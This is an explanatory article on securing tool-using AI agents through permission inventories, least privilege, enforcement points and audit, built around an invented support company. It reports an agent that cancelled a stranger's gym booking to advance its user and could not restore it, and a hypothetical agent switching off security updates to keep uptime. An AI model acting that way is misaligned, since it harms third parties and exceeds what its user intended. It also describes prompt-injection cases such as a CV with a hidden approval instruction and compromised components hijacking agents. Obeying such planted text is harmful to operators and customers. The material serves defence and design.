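# Securing the actions of AI agents: tool permissions, credentials and audit logs

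## What changes when an AI assistant can act

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can close a support ticket, open a file or send an email, often with nobody checking each step. Securing an agent means controlling what it can change and with whose permission, and keeping a record detailed enough to reconstruct what it did. Most of the ideas come from computer security and are older than language models, some by decades.

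In May 2026 six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. By then developers had already built many tools for agents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 177,436 in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

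### One request, with and without tools

An invented company sells software subscriptions and uses an AI agent to handle customer support. Each message sent to its support address becomes a ticket for the agent to deal with. The company is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does. An outside firm, the vendor, runs the agent on the company's behalf. The agent has three tools, which let it update a ticket, fetch a file or web page, and send an email. As illustrative numbers, 400 tickets arrive on an ordinary day and the agent uses its tools four times on each.

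Suppose a customer writes that she has paid an invoice twice and would like a copy of it. A chatbot without tools can only tell an employee to find the invoice, attach it to a reply and pass the ticket to the billing team. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this as the user becoming the model's hands. The process is slow, but if the chatbot has picked the wrong invoice, the employee has a chance to notice before sending it.

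With the agent, the same message sets off a different sequence:

1. The vendor's software sends the model the customer's message, the operator's standing instructions and a description of the three tools, including the details that each tool needs.
2. The model produces a structured request to use the fetch tool on a particular invoice.
3. Software outside the model reads the request and runs it, presenting a credential (a password or a digital token, for instance) that the company's file store accepts.
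4. The file store returns the invoice, and the software adds its text to the conversation.
5. The model, now with the invoice in front of it, requests an email to the customer and then a change to the ticket. The software runs both. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

Each of those requests is a tool call, a structured request by the model that makes an outside system do something. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". If the model describes sending an email, a tool still has to send it. Between steps 2 and 3, ordinary software therefore always holds a proposed action that has not happened yet, and it can refuse that action.

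Who controls that moment depends on where the tool runs. According to Anthropic, the developer's own application executes most tool calls and reports the results. Anthropic's servers execute a few tools, including web search and web fetching, and one request from the application can trigger several searches before it gets a response. The application then usually receives an account of the calls after they have run. When an operator buys an agent from a vendor, the operator's own software may receive nothing until a request reaches the ticket system or the file store.

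The write path covers everything between an instruction and a lasting change outside the model. It includes the text the model reads, the tool it calls, the credential the software presents and the system that changes. Reading also belongs in the analysis, even though fetching a file changes nothing by itself. Surapani and colleagues say that reads need authorisation as well as writes, partly because an agent that can read private data and also send messages can leak that data.

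Having a person approve every call is impractical. Four calls on each of 400 tickets a day makes 1,600 calls, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need almost 27 hours. People can check a few, such as refunds or messages to unfamiliar addresses, but software has to allow or refuse the rest.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. Its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port (Model Context Protocol website). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to a release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

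### Four questions to ask before deployment

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how a system could come to harm before it does. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to asking what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. For an agent with tools, it helps to make the middle two questions more concrete by asking what is worth protecting, who could cause harm, by what route, and what would stop the harm or reveal it. Guidance from UK Government Security recommends doing this in the design and build phase, when a team can still change the answers easily.

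The support company has to protect its customer records and invoices, the accuracy of the tickets that staff rely on, and its reputation as a sender of email. A fraudulent message from its real address is far more convincing than one from a stranger's.

According to Surapani and colleagues, harm could come from a careless or malicious user, an outsider who controls a document or web page that the agent will read, a tool supplier who misdescribes a tool, or an insider who grants too much access. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions cover the whole file system. Under the UK guidance, teams should also look for non-malicious failures. The support agent, for example, could attach the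 wrong customer's invoice by mistake.

The route is the hardest of the four to foresee. Another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases involves an agent much like this one, which sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and an attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked once at start-up, the attacker reaches account-management functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A team that thought only about suspicious messages would miss this attack, because it doesn't require tricking the model with words.

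A limit on tools or credentials is usually what would stop the harm, and a log is usually what would reveal it. For example, a limit on who the agent can email can prevent a leak, whereas a log of its emails helps only after the first one has been sent.

### Instructions hidden in the reading matter

In a prompt injection, the model treats text in the material an agent reads as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the system will read the CV.

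In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the usual fix does not work for this problem. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but neither measure creates a separation within the model.

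A further difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on instructions it encounters during a task (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. If it is summarising one software issue and finds that the issue depends on another, it may sensibly read both. These cases differ from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents lack good ways to tell where an instruction came from.

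Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In July 2026, Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that, on a benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases within fifteen attempts. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to that point on the same kind of test. Software around the model also helps. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios when one added layer scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. The success rate was 3.7% without those layers.

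These rates are good for a model but less reassuring for a support desk, because anyone can write to a support address and an attacker can make fifteen attempts by sending fifteen messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 withstood attacks in chat better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an agent. Benchmark rates do not carry over directly to a particular deployment, where attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers. Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case, while David C says only that it may never be complete. An operator can plan the same way under either view. David C advises assuming that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and asking whether the worst result would be tolerable.

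### The confused deputy

A successful injection does harm because the agent has permissions that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing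 records.

The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler's own permission was enough. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. Blocking the billing file by name leaves the other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory stops people who are allowed to write there. He prefers a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user would not have one.

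David C argues that language models are a worse case than Hardy's compiler, and calls them "inherently confusable". The compiler kept its two jobs in separate pieces of code, so engineers could attach the right authority to each, but a model handles the operator's instructions and a stranger's in one stretch of text.

An agent's actions also involve more parties. In the support example, the model picks the action, the customer asked for it, the vendor's software holds the credential, and the company's file store carries out the request. These roles are separate because a model can only produce requests, so another program has to hold the credential, and because the file store was probably in place years before the agent. But the file store can check only that the credential is valid. Unless somebody has arranged to pass the information along, it cannot determine which customer's message led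 to the request, or whether any customer's did.

Security engineers use the term "principal" for a person, organisation or program whose authority can be granted, limited and recorded. Surapani and colleagues arrange an agent's principals in layers, from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any helper agents down to the services that do the work. In a well-built system, each layer has no more authority than the one above it. They assign both the credentials and the responsibility to the operator's layer. When a vendor is involved, that layer is split between two firms, because the vendor holds the credentials while the company using the agent remains responsible for it.

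### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each principal only the access its current task needs. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It is the most direct protection against a confused deputy, because nobody can misuse authority that the deputy does not have.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate it with a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their code, to say that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to the rest of GitLab or anything else open in the user's browser. Similarly, an agent helping the customer who paid twice should be able only to read her invoices, email the address already on her account and edit her ticket. Even if the model then followed an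 injected instruction to send another customer's records elsewhere, the file store would block access to the records and the mail system would block the email.

Such a permission is harder to set for an agent than for ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. An agent's needs change with each request. If the GitLab user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. By then it may also have read comments by strangers, which makes it a poor judge of its own new permissions. The support agent handles 400 tickets a day, each calling for different files and a different recipient, so a permission that the company sets once to cover them all will be too wide for any one of them.

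## Listing what each tool can change and who can influence it

Before the support company can narrow its agent's permissions, it has to find out what they allow together. A table with one row per tool is enough. Each row records what the tool can alter, whether anyone can undo the change, who can send text to the agent through the tool, where its output goes, and which credential it uses. The invented company's table might look like this on the day the vendor switches the agent on, before anyone has narrowed its permissions.

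| Tool | What it can alter | Can anyone undo it? | Who can put text in front of the agent through it? | Where does its output go? | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a ticket | The text, status and assignee of any ticket | Usually, from the ticket's history | Anyone who writes to the support address; staff who add notes | Staff, the customer if the note is public, and the agent when it next opens the ticket | The vendor's account in the ticket system, which can edit every ticket |
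| Fetch a file or web page | Nothing in the file store; possibly something on an outside site | No, once the outside site has received the request | Staff and customers who supply files; the owner of any page the agent opens | The agent's conversation; the web address itself goes to the outside site | A key that can read the whole file store; none for public web pages |
| Send an email | The recipient's inbox, and the company's reputation | No | Nobody directly, but replies arrive as new tickets | Any email address | The login for the support mailbox |

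The column on what a tool can change is easy to get wrong because people tend to fill it in from the tool's description. The ticket tool is meant to update the current ticket, but the vendor's account can edit every ticket, so the right entry is "any ticket". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Tools that run on an employee's own computer can have even wider access. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that staff install without approval, cites documentation that local MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent, run with the permissions of the user's account. A tool meant for one folder may therefore be able to open anything its user can. The credential column also matters because a thief who steals a token from a vendor can use it without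 using the agent, as happened to customers of Salesloft's Drift assistant in 2025.

In the column on incoming text, the company should list the people who wrote what a tool returns, who may not be the people who use it. Employees run the file store, but it holds attachments sent by customers, so customers belong in that cell. The entry in the undo column depends on whether some operation reverses the change and whether anybody would notice in time to use it. Staff can reopen a wrongly closed ticket from its history, but that is little use to a customer who has already cancelled.

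### Why "read-only" is a poor guide

A quicker inventory would mark each tool as reading or writing and concentrate on the ones that write. Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted public tools in roughly this way in *How are AI agents used?* Stein collected the 177,436 tools that Surapani and colleagues cite, and a language model labelled each one as a tool for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing data) or action (modifying something outside the agent). Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the labels.

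Of the tools, 50.6% only perceive and 36.0% act, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Downloads are only a rough measure of use because they count installations, not tool calls, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. The data also exclude private tools and may mostly show what developers were trying out. The shift towards tools that can act is large, but the 65% is not the share of agents' tool calls that change something.

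Most of that shift came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are the hardest to inventory, because a browser tool can change anything its user could change by clicking. Stein notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser can download either the file a task needs or malware.

Under these labels, the support agent has two action tools and one perception tool, the fetch tool. But fetching a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, so if the agent includes a customer's details in the address, the site's owner receives them even if the page is blank. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, counts any tool that can make a web request as a way for data to leak, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in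 Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, was a public case of private data leaking through an assistant used mainly for reading. Opening a web address can also trigger a change, such as confirming a subscription.

The agent can change a ticket, but the ticket also contains text from a stranger. The agent may copy a sentence from a customer's message into an internal note, where the next employee to open the ticket reads it as the company's own words. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps, one of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from and where it can go. A tool appears on both maps. For example, the agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and outsiders can leave instructions there. In the table, the credential belongs to the map of authority, and the columns on incoming text and output belong to the map of information.

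Sending email is the clearest write action of the three and the hardest to undo, because the company cannot recall a message from someone else's inbox. Labeling actions only as read or write would put it in the same class as a ticket update, which staff can reverse in seconds.

### Judging tools in combination

An agent with one tool that reads invoices and another that sends email can send an invoice to a stranger, even if each tool looks acceptable on its own. After listing the tools, the company therefore needs to check whether each tool's output could feed any of the others.

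The number of ordered pairs is n × (n − 1) for n tools. The support agent's three tools give 6:

- Ticket to fetch: a link in a customer's message determines which page the agent opens.
- Ticket to email: a customer's text shapes a message that the company sends.
- Fetch to email: the contents of a file leave the company.
- Fetch to ticket: text from a web page becomes a note that staff trust.
- Email to ticket: a reply comes back as a new ticket.
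- Email to fetch: the sending tool returns little more than a delivery notice, so this is the weakest of the six.

An agent with ten tools has 90 possible sequences of two different tools and 720 of three. Few teams will check all of these by hand, so a short test that picks out the dangerous combinations is useful.

In June 2025, Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", published a test he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker can get an agent with all three to find private data and send it to them. The support agent has all three. A single tool can too. Willison cites an MCP server for GitHub that could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Vendors promptly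 fixed almost all the cases he collected, usually by blocking the way data could leave, but they cannot block it for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers. Willison was still using the test in 2026, when he filed an account of OpenAI's ChatGPT Work under "lethal trifecta".

Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily trick" such an agent. That is too strong for the best current models, given the benchmark results for Claude Opus 5. His test is still useful for identifying what an attacker would gain from a rare success, which is the same even with a better model.

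Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to validate them. Meta gives the example of an imaginary email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run without any sensitive data, which removes B. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which controls C.

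The support company has fewer options. It can't drop A, because strangers write to a support desk, or B, because customers ask for their invoices. That leaves C. Limiting email to the address on the customer's account would prevent most of the leak, but C would still apply because updating a ticket changes state. If each approval took a minute, approving even one update per ticket would take a person nearly seven hours a day. The realistic option is to have software validate the updates, for instance by checking that the agent is editing only the ticket it is working on.

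An agent can also switch between permitted pairs during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. The order matters because text the agent has read on the open web stays in its conversation after the switch.

### Damage without a leak, and harm without an attacker

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so some agents that pass it can still do serious damage. If the support company ran a simpler agent that could read and close tickets but couldn't send anything out, a planted instruction could still make it close every open ticket. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a larger case at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant and used an agent to sort incoming software issues. An attack that began with a prompt injection against that agent ended with OpenClaw, a personal-assistant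 agent, installed with full system access on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

The Rule of Two does better on this point, because C includes any change of state. It is weaker for agents that combine A and C. Meta says that an injection has "no meaningful impact" on an agent with no access to sensitive data or systems. But an agent that reads strangers' messages and sends mail from the company's real address could send convincing fraudulent messages without seeing any customer records. The rule restricts this agent only if the operator counts the mailbox as a sensitive system. Meta lists spam, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes among the threats that remain even when an agent satisfies the rule.

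Both tests also begin with hostile text, but an Australian case from August 2026 apparently involved none. According to Information Age, a man identified as Andrew asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes, and it found a way to book them far earlier than the gym allowed. When he asked whether it could move him up from fourth on the waiting list for another class, the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved him to third. He asked it to put that person back, and it said it couldn't.

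The story rests largely on Andrew's own account, and many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse to do this. Still, the sequence is plausible enough that Bruce Schneier had been using a similar one as a hypothetical in his talks, as he writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

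The agent had the permissions of an ordinary gym member. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. An inventory based on the tool's purpose would have listed only Andrew's bookings as changeable, but the agent could change everyone's. The case also shows why it is worth checking separately whether an agent can undo its actions. The agent could remove a person from the list with one request, but it had no way to carry out the different operation needed to restore them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two considers reversibility.

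The day after the story appeared, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected it to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a stated objective by a route that conflicts with what the user wanted. This belongs to the behaviour risks in the May guidance from the six agencies, which divides the dangers of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
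- Design and configuration risks come from how a team assembles the system, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks come from what the agent chooses to do. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, through which one agent's invented answer can become another's accepted fact.
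- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a result, such as a wrongly approved payment, and nobody can work out which of them caused it.

The inventory helps most with privilege risks. Its output column also shows some of the structural risks, if the company lists other agents among the readers. The inventory shows what a misbehaving agent could reach, but it can't predict how an agent will behave.

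### When several agents influence one another

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance illustrates privilege risks with a hypothetical procurement department. An organisation uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without question. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, partly because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

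The organisation had judged the tool by the tool's function. For the inventory, it should have asked what someone in control of the tool could get the agent to do, and what that agent could then get other agents to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to calculate this at the design stage. Least privilege limits what one identity can access, and "least autonomy" also limits what becomes possible when that identity's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

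The calculation starts with a tree of everything the agents can touch. The whole company is at the top, with divisions, departments and individual resources below. Parisel measures how far apart two resources are by finding the lowest branch that contains both, at depth D, where the top of the tree has depth 0. The distance is then multiplied by a factor F, between 1 and 2, for the more sensitive of the two. The result is the "blast radius":

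$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Before the sensitivity factor is applied, the distance between two resources is 1/2 if they share only the company, 1/8 if they also share a division, and 1/32 if they also share a department. A large blast radius means that someone holds, or can reach, permissions in distant parts of the organisation.

The next step is to find out which agents can influence which. An agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages directly. Parisel treats a message channel as running both ways, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which can contain instructions. A link counts if the widest distance between the relevant permissions of the two agents reaches a threshold the organisation has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents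 further along its links can do.

A system passes if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a fixed budget.
2. The organisation has explicitly allowed every link.
3. No agents form a dangerous combination. One example is an agent that can influence another whose approval it needs. Another is a chain of influence that joins areas the organisation meant to keep separate.

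Suppose the support company adds a refunds agent, which reads tickets and payment records and pays customers back. The support agent writes tickets, so it can influence the refunds agent. Tickets belong to customer service and payment records to finance, and the two branches meet only at the top of the tree. If payment records have a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the blast radius is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. With the threshold of about 0.22 and the budget of 0.5 from Parisel's worked example, the link counts. The support agent exceeds its budget, even though it has no refund tool and a review of its permissions one at a time would have found nothing new.

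The third condition rules out cases that the budget allows. In Parisel's example, one agent can write wire transfers and place authorisations in a queue, and another reads that queue and has access to a software release. Both stay well within the budget, at about 0.22. They fail the third condition because the first agent's authorisation unlocks the second agent's access, and the first agent can also influence the second.

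The method has large gaps. Blast radius depends on where resources are, not on what the agent does to them, so reading a file and deleting it get the same score. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity but omit availability and financial loss, which both matter to a support desk. The calculation also omits strangers who write to the support address, unless the operator enters them as if they were another agent. A link means only that influence is possible, so some warnings will concern routes that nobody could use in practice. Parisel tests the method on an invented company and leaves its accuracy to future work. A company with one agent and three tools will learn more, with less work, from the table and the list of six pairs. The calculation becomes more useful when a company has a dozen agents that share queues and folders.

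### Permissions that grow

Parisel's procedure has seven steps, and an organisation has to repeat the last three whenever permissions, resources or workflows change. These changes happen often, usually without anyone deciding to make the agent more powerful. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick to set up and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team then grants broader access than it intended instead of designing a new role.

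The original role was already broader than it sounded. Read access across the whole company gives an agent private data, which is one of the three parts of Willison's trifecta, though not the other two. Microsoft points out that an agent's separate connections to mail, documents, tickets and code can each seem harmless but together allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. If a different team approves each connection, the agent can end up with too much access even when each approval is reasonable.

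The same could easily happen at the support company. After six good months, somebody proposes letting the agent issue refunds itself. Such tools are no longer unusual. Stein counted 47 public servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The new tool adds one row to the table and doubles the ordered pairs of tools from 6 to 12. The existing rows also need another look, because a stranger's message that could previously cause, at worst, a bad email or a spoiled ticket can now lead to a payment. Microsoft recommends mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes materially. For this agent, that would mean reviewing all four tools together before the refund tool goes live.

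## Limiting what each tool may do

When the vendor first switches it on, the support agent can email anyone, read the whole file store and edit every ticket, though hardly any of its work requires that much access. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an operator can narrow an agent's permissions: which tools the agent can see, whether it may call a tool at the current step, which arguments it may pass, how much data the tool returns, and which permissions a helper agent inherits. Operators often limit only which tools the agent can see, which leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before.

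### The five levels

If a model can see a tool, a hidden instruction can potentially get the model to use it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, therefore treat visibility as a temporary grant of authority. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete mail. If it can see them while it reads a stranger's message, safety depends entirely on the model refusing malicious instructions. Iyer and Babu's method hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it, for instance by confirming the recipient. The text of an email can never count as that confirmation, because an attacker could have written it. The surrounding software must also reject calls to hidden tools, since a model can still generate a call to a tool that isn't on its list.

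Even a visible tool need not be available at every step. The support agent needs to send a reply once it has an answer, but not while it is reading the customer's attachment. After it has replied, it has no reason to reply again until the customer writes back. Blocking replies until then would also stop an agent stuck in a loop from sending the same message repeatedly.

The most useful limits for the support agent are on arguments, the details passed with a tool call, such as a recipient, a file or an amount. The company can't take away the agent's email, but it can set who the agent may email. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an email tool should distinguish drafts from sent messages, internal recipients from external ones, and recipients someone approved from those the model inferred.

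Limiting the data a tool returns matters because a model cannot leak data it has never received. An invoice might contain a postal address, a tax number and the last digits of a payment card, but the agent needs only the invoice's number, date and amount to choose the right one. The file tool can return those three fields and a reference to the file, and the mail tool can use the reference to attach the file. The reference is similar to the capability Hardy wanted for his compiler.

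The last level concerns agents that hand part of a job to other agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the payment goes through under a valid credential. The finance agent should have received a narrower permission than the first agent's, tied to the one task and set to expire.

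*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents. In its design, software sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent has seen any code or tool output, and helpers can receive authority only within that ceiling. The agent proposes how much each helper should get, so the ceiling still limits what helpers can receive if hidden text later influences the proposal.

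### The support agent's tools, redesigned

Applied to the support agent, these limits turn three general tools into six specific ones:

| Original tool | Replacement | What the software fixes, whatever the model requests |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Reply to the person who opened the ticket | The recipient, and attachments from that customer's account only |
| Fetch a file or web page | Read an invoice | The customer's own invoice folder |
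| | Read a web page | The company's help site and status page |
| Update a ticket | Draft an internal note | The current ticket; the note carries a label saying that the agent wrote it |
| | Post a public comment | The current ticket |
| | Close the ticket | The current ticket, which the customer can reopen by replying |

To see how much this changes, suppose the company has 20,000 customers with 12 invoices each, and its ticket system holds about 100,000 tickets, a year's worth. The next table shows how much an instruction hidden in one ticket could reach.

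| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email recipients | Any address, including all 20,000 customers | 1 |
| Invoices the agent can read | 240,000 | 12 |
| Tickets it can change | 100,000 | 1 |
| Websites it can contact | Any | 2 |

Over a day of 400 tickets, the agent can still write to 400 people and read 4,800 invoices. But someone who hides an instruction in a support request can at most get the agent to send them their own invoices.

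Which customer's folder the tool can open depends on how the software matches a ticket to an account. The software must use the sender's address or a login, never the message text, so that a message beginning "I'm writing on behalf of" another customer doesn't open that customer's folder. If someone forges the sender's address, the reply goes to the address's real owner, who receives only her own records.

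The redesign increases the number of tools from three to six, which raises the number of ordered pairs from 6 to 30. The company has to review the pairs again, even though each can now do much less. The agent can also still make mistakes within its limits, such as attaching the wrong one of the customer's 12 invoices, promising a discount that doesn't exist, or closing a ticket too early. Iyer and Babu likewise list bad arguments and misuse after authorisation among the problems that hiding tools does not prevent.

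The limits in the "after" column are also only as reliable as the software that enforces them. If the vendor's key to the file store still opens all 240,000 invoices, only the vendor's code enforces the limit of 12.

### The enforcement point

An enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. Suppose the model proposes to reply on ticket 5102 and attach invoice 884. The check runs as follows:

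1. The enforcement point receives the proposed call before any tool has run.
2. It establishes the caller's identity from the credential. This is the support agent, and not, say, a scheduling component that shares its server.
3. It looks up the task. The ticket system confirms that ticket 5102 is open, and returns the customer's account.
4. It compares the arguments with the task. Invoice 884 belongs to the same account, and the reply will go to the address that opened the ticket.
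5. It applies the company's standing rules, such as one reply for each message from the customer.
6. It allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person.
7. If the call goes ahead, the file store and the mail system check it again under their own rules.

The facts in steps 3 and 4 have to come from the ticket system and the file store. Surapani and colleagues warn that some policy checks rely on information from the model they are supposed to control. If the model supplies the name of the customer it is helping, a hidden instruction can make it give a different name.

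If a permission check breaks, the service should refuse the call. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes an experimental set-up in which one version of the service treats a missing or malformed policy decision as a refusal. The service returns refusals to the agent, which can then try something else. This helps when the agent has made an innocent mistake, but a run of refusals on one ticket is a reason to stop the agent and have someone investigate.

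Operators can't assume that their software already limits what each tool may do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that frameworks commonly control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call by default.

Surapani and colleagues count six places to put the check, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the data. A guard close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent may be able to reach the tool by a route that avoids the guard. The service that holds the data can always block a request, but often has only a valid credential to judge it by. In the support example, the vendor's software has information about ticket 5102 that the company's file store lacks. The company could require a ticket number with every file request and have its own software look the ticket up, which would give it a check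 that doesn't depend on the vendor's.

Microsoft similarly advises that each downstream service check permissions again on every call. Otherwise, one integration that relies on an earlier check can undermine the checks in all the others.

### Why prompts and start-up checks are not enough

An instruction such as "never email anyone except the customer" is easy to write and reduces the number of bad tool calls the agent proposes. Training the model to put its operator's instructions first also helps. Surapani and colleagues consider both measures a useful first filter, but they don't count a prompt as an enforcement point, because it cannot intercept a call and leaves no record of a decision.

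Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A software rule that fixes the recipient gives the same answer every time.

A software check can also fail if it runs only once. In the Australian Signals Directorate's case of the compromised scheduling component, the agent had stored an "allow" decision at start-up. After the takeover, it kept using that decision for account functions that should have required a check on every request.

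The system needed to check each call against current facts, such as which component was making the call and whether that component's ticket gave it any reason to change an account. The scheduling component could then have read a calendar but not changed account details. Repeating the start-up check before every call would not have been enough, because a rule that still gave the component broad access would have allowed every call. If the check against current facts had failed, separating the support agent from the billing agent would have limited the damage.

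Permissions can also become outdated without an attacker. If a customer withdraws her request or a colleague resolves the ticket by phone, a call that was reasonable ten minutes ago no longer is, but the credential may remain valid for hours. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that rules on individual calls can permit an action after the evidence for it is out of date. The support company can handle much of this by checking the ticket's status before each call and withdrawing access when the ticket closes. *CreepScope* (2026) treats that withdrawal as a separate requirement, because an agent whose calls were all authorised can still keep its access after the last one.

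### Where the rules come from

The oldest way to produce the rules that the enforcement point applies is to write them by hand, which lets people review them before use. This works less well when the agent's tasks vary. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that rule writers cannot foresee every context, so fixed rules will be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers write rules for different contexts, or have a tool generate them, and can review them before the agent runs.

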